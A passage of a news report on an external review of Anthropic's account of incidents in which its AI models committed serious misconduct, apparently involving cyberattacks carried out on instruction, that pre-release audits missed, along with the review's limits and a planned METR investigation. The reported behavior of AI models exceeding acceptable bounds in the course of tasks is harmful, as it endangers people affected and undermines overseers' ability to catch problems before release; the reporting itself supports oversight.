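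Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they didn't test the models or examine a fresh sample of transcripts. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

Anthropic accepts that its audits missed serious misconduct and that it remains difficult to reliably find the worst behavior before release. It maintains that the behavior in its incidents is unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack, and that the safeguards on its released models would further protect against it. It found no sign in the incidents that a model was pursuing goals beyond its assigned task. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to its employees for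 a separate investigation of the incidents, along with transcripts from outside the period when they occurred, so METR will not have to rely on the cases that Anthropic's own search selected.
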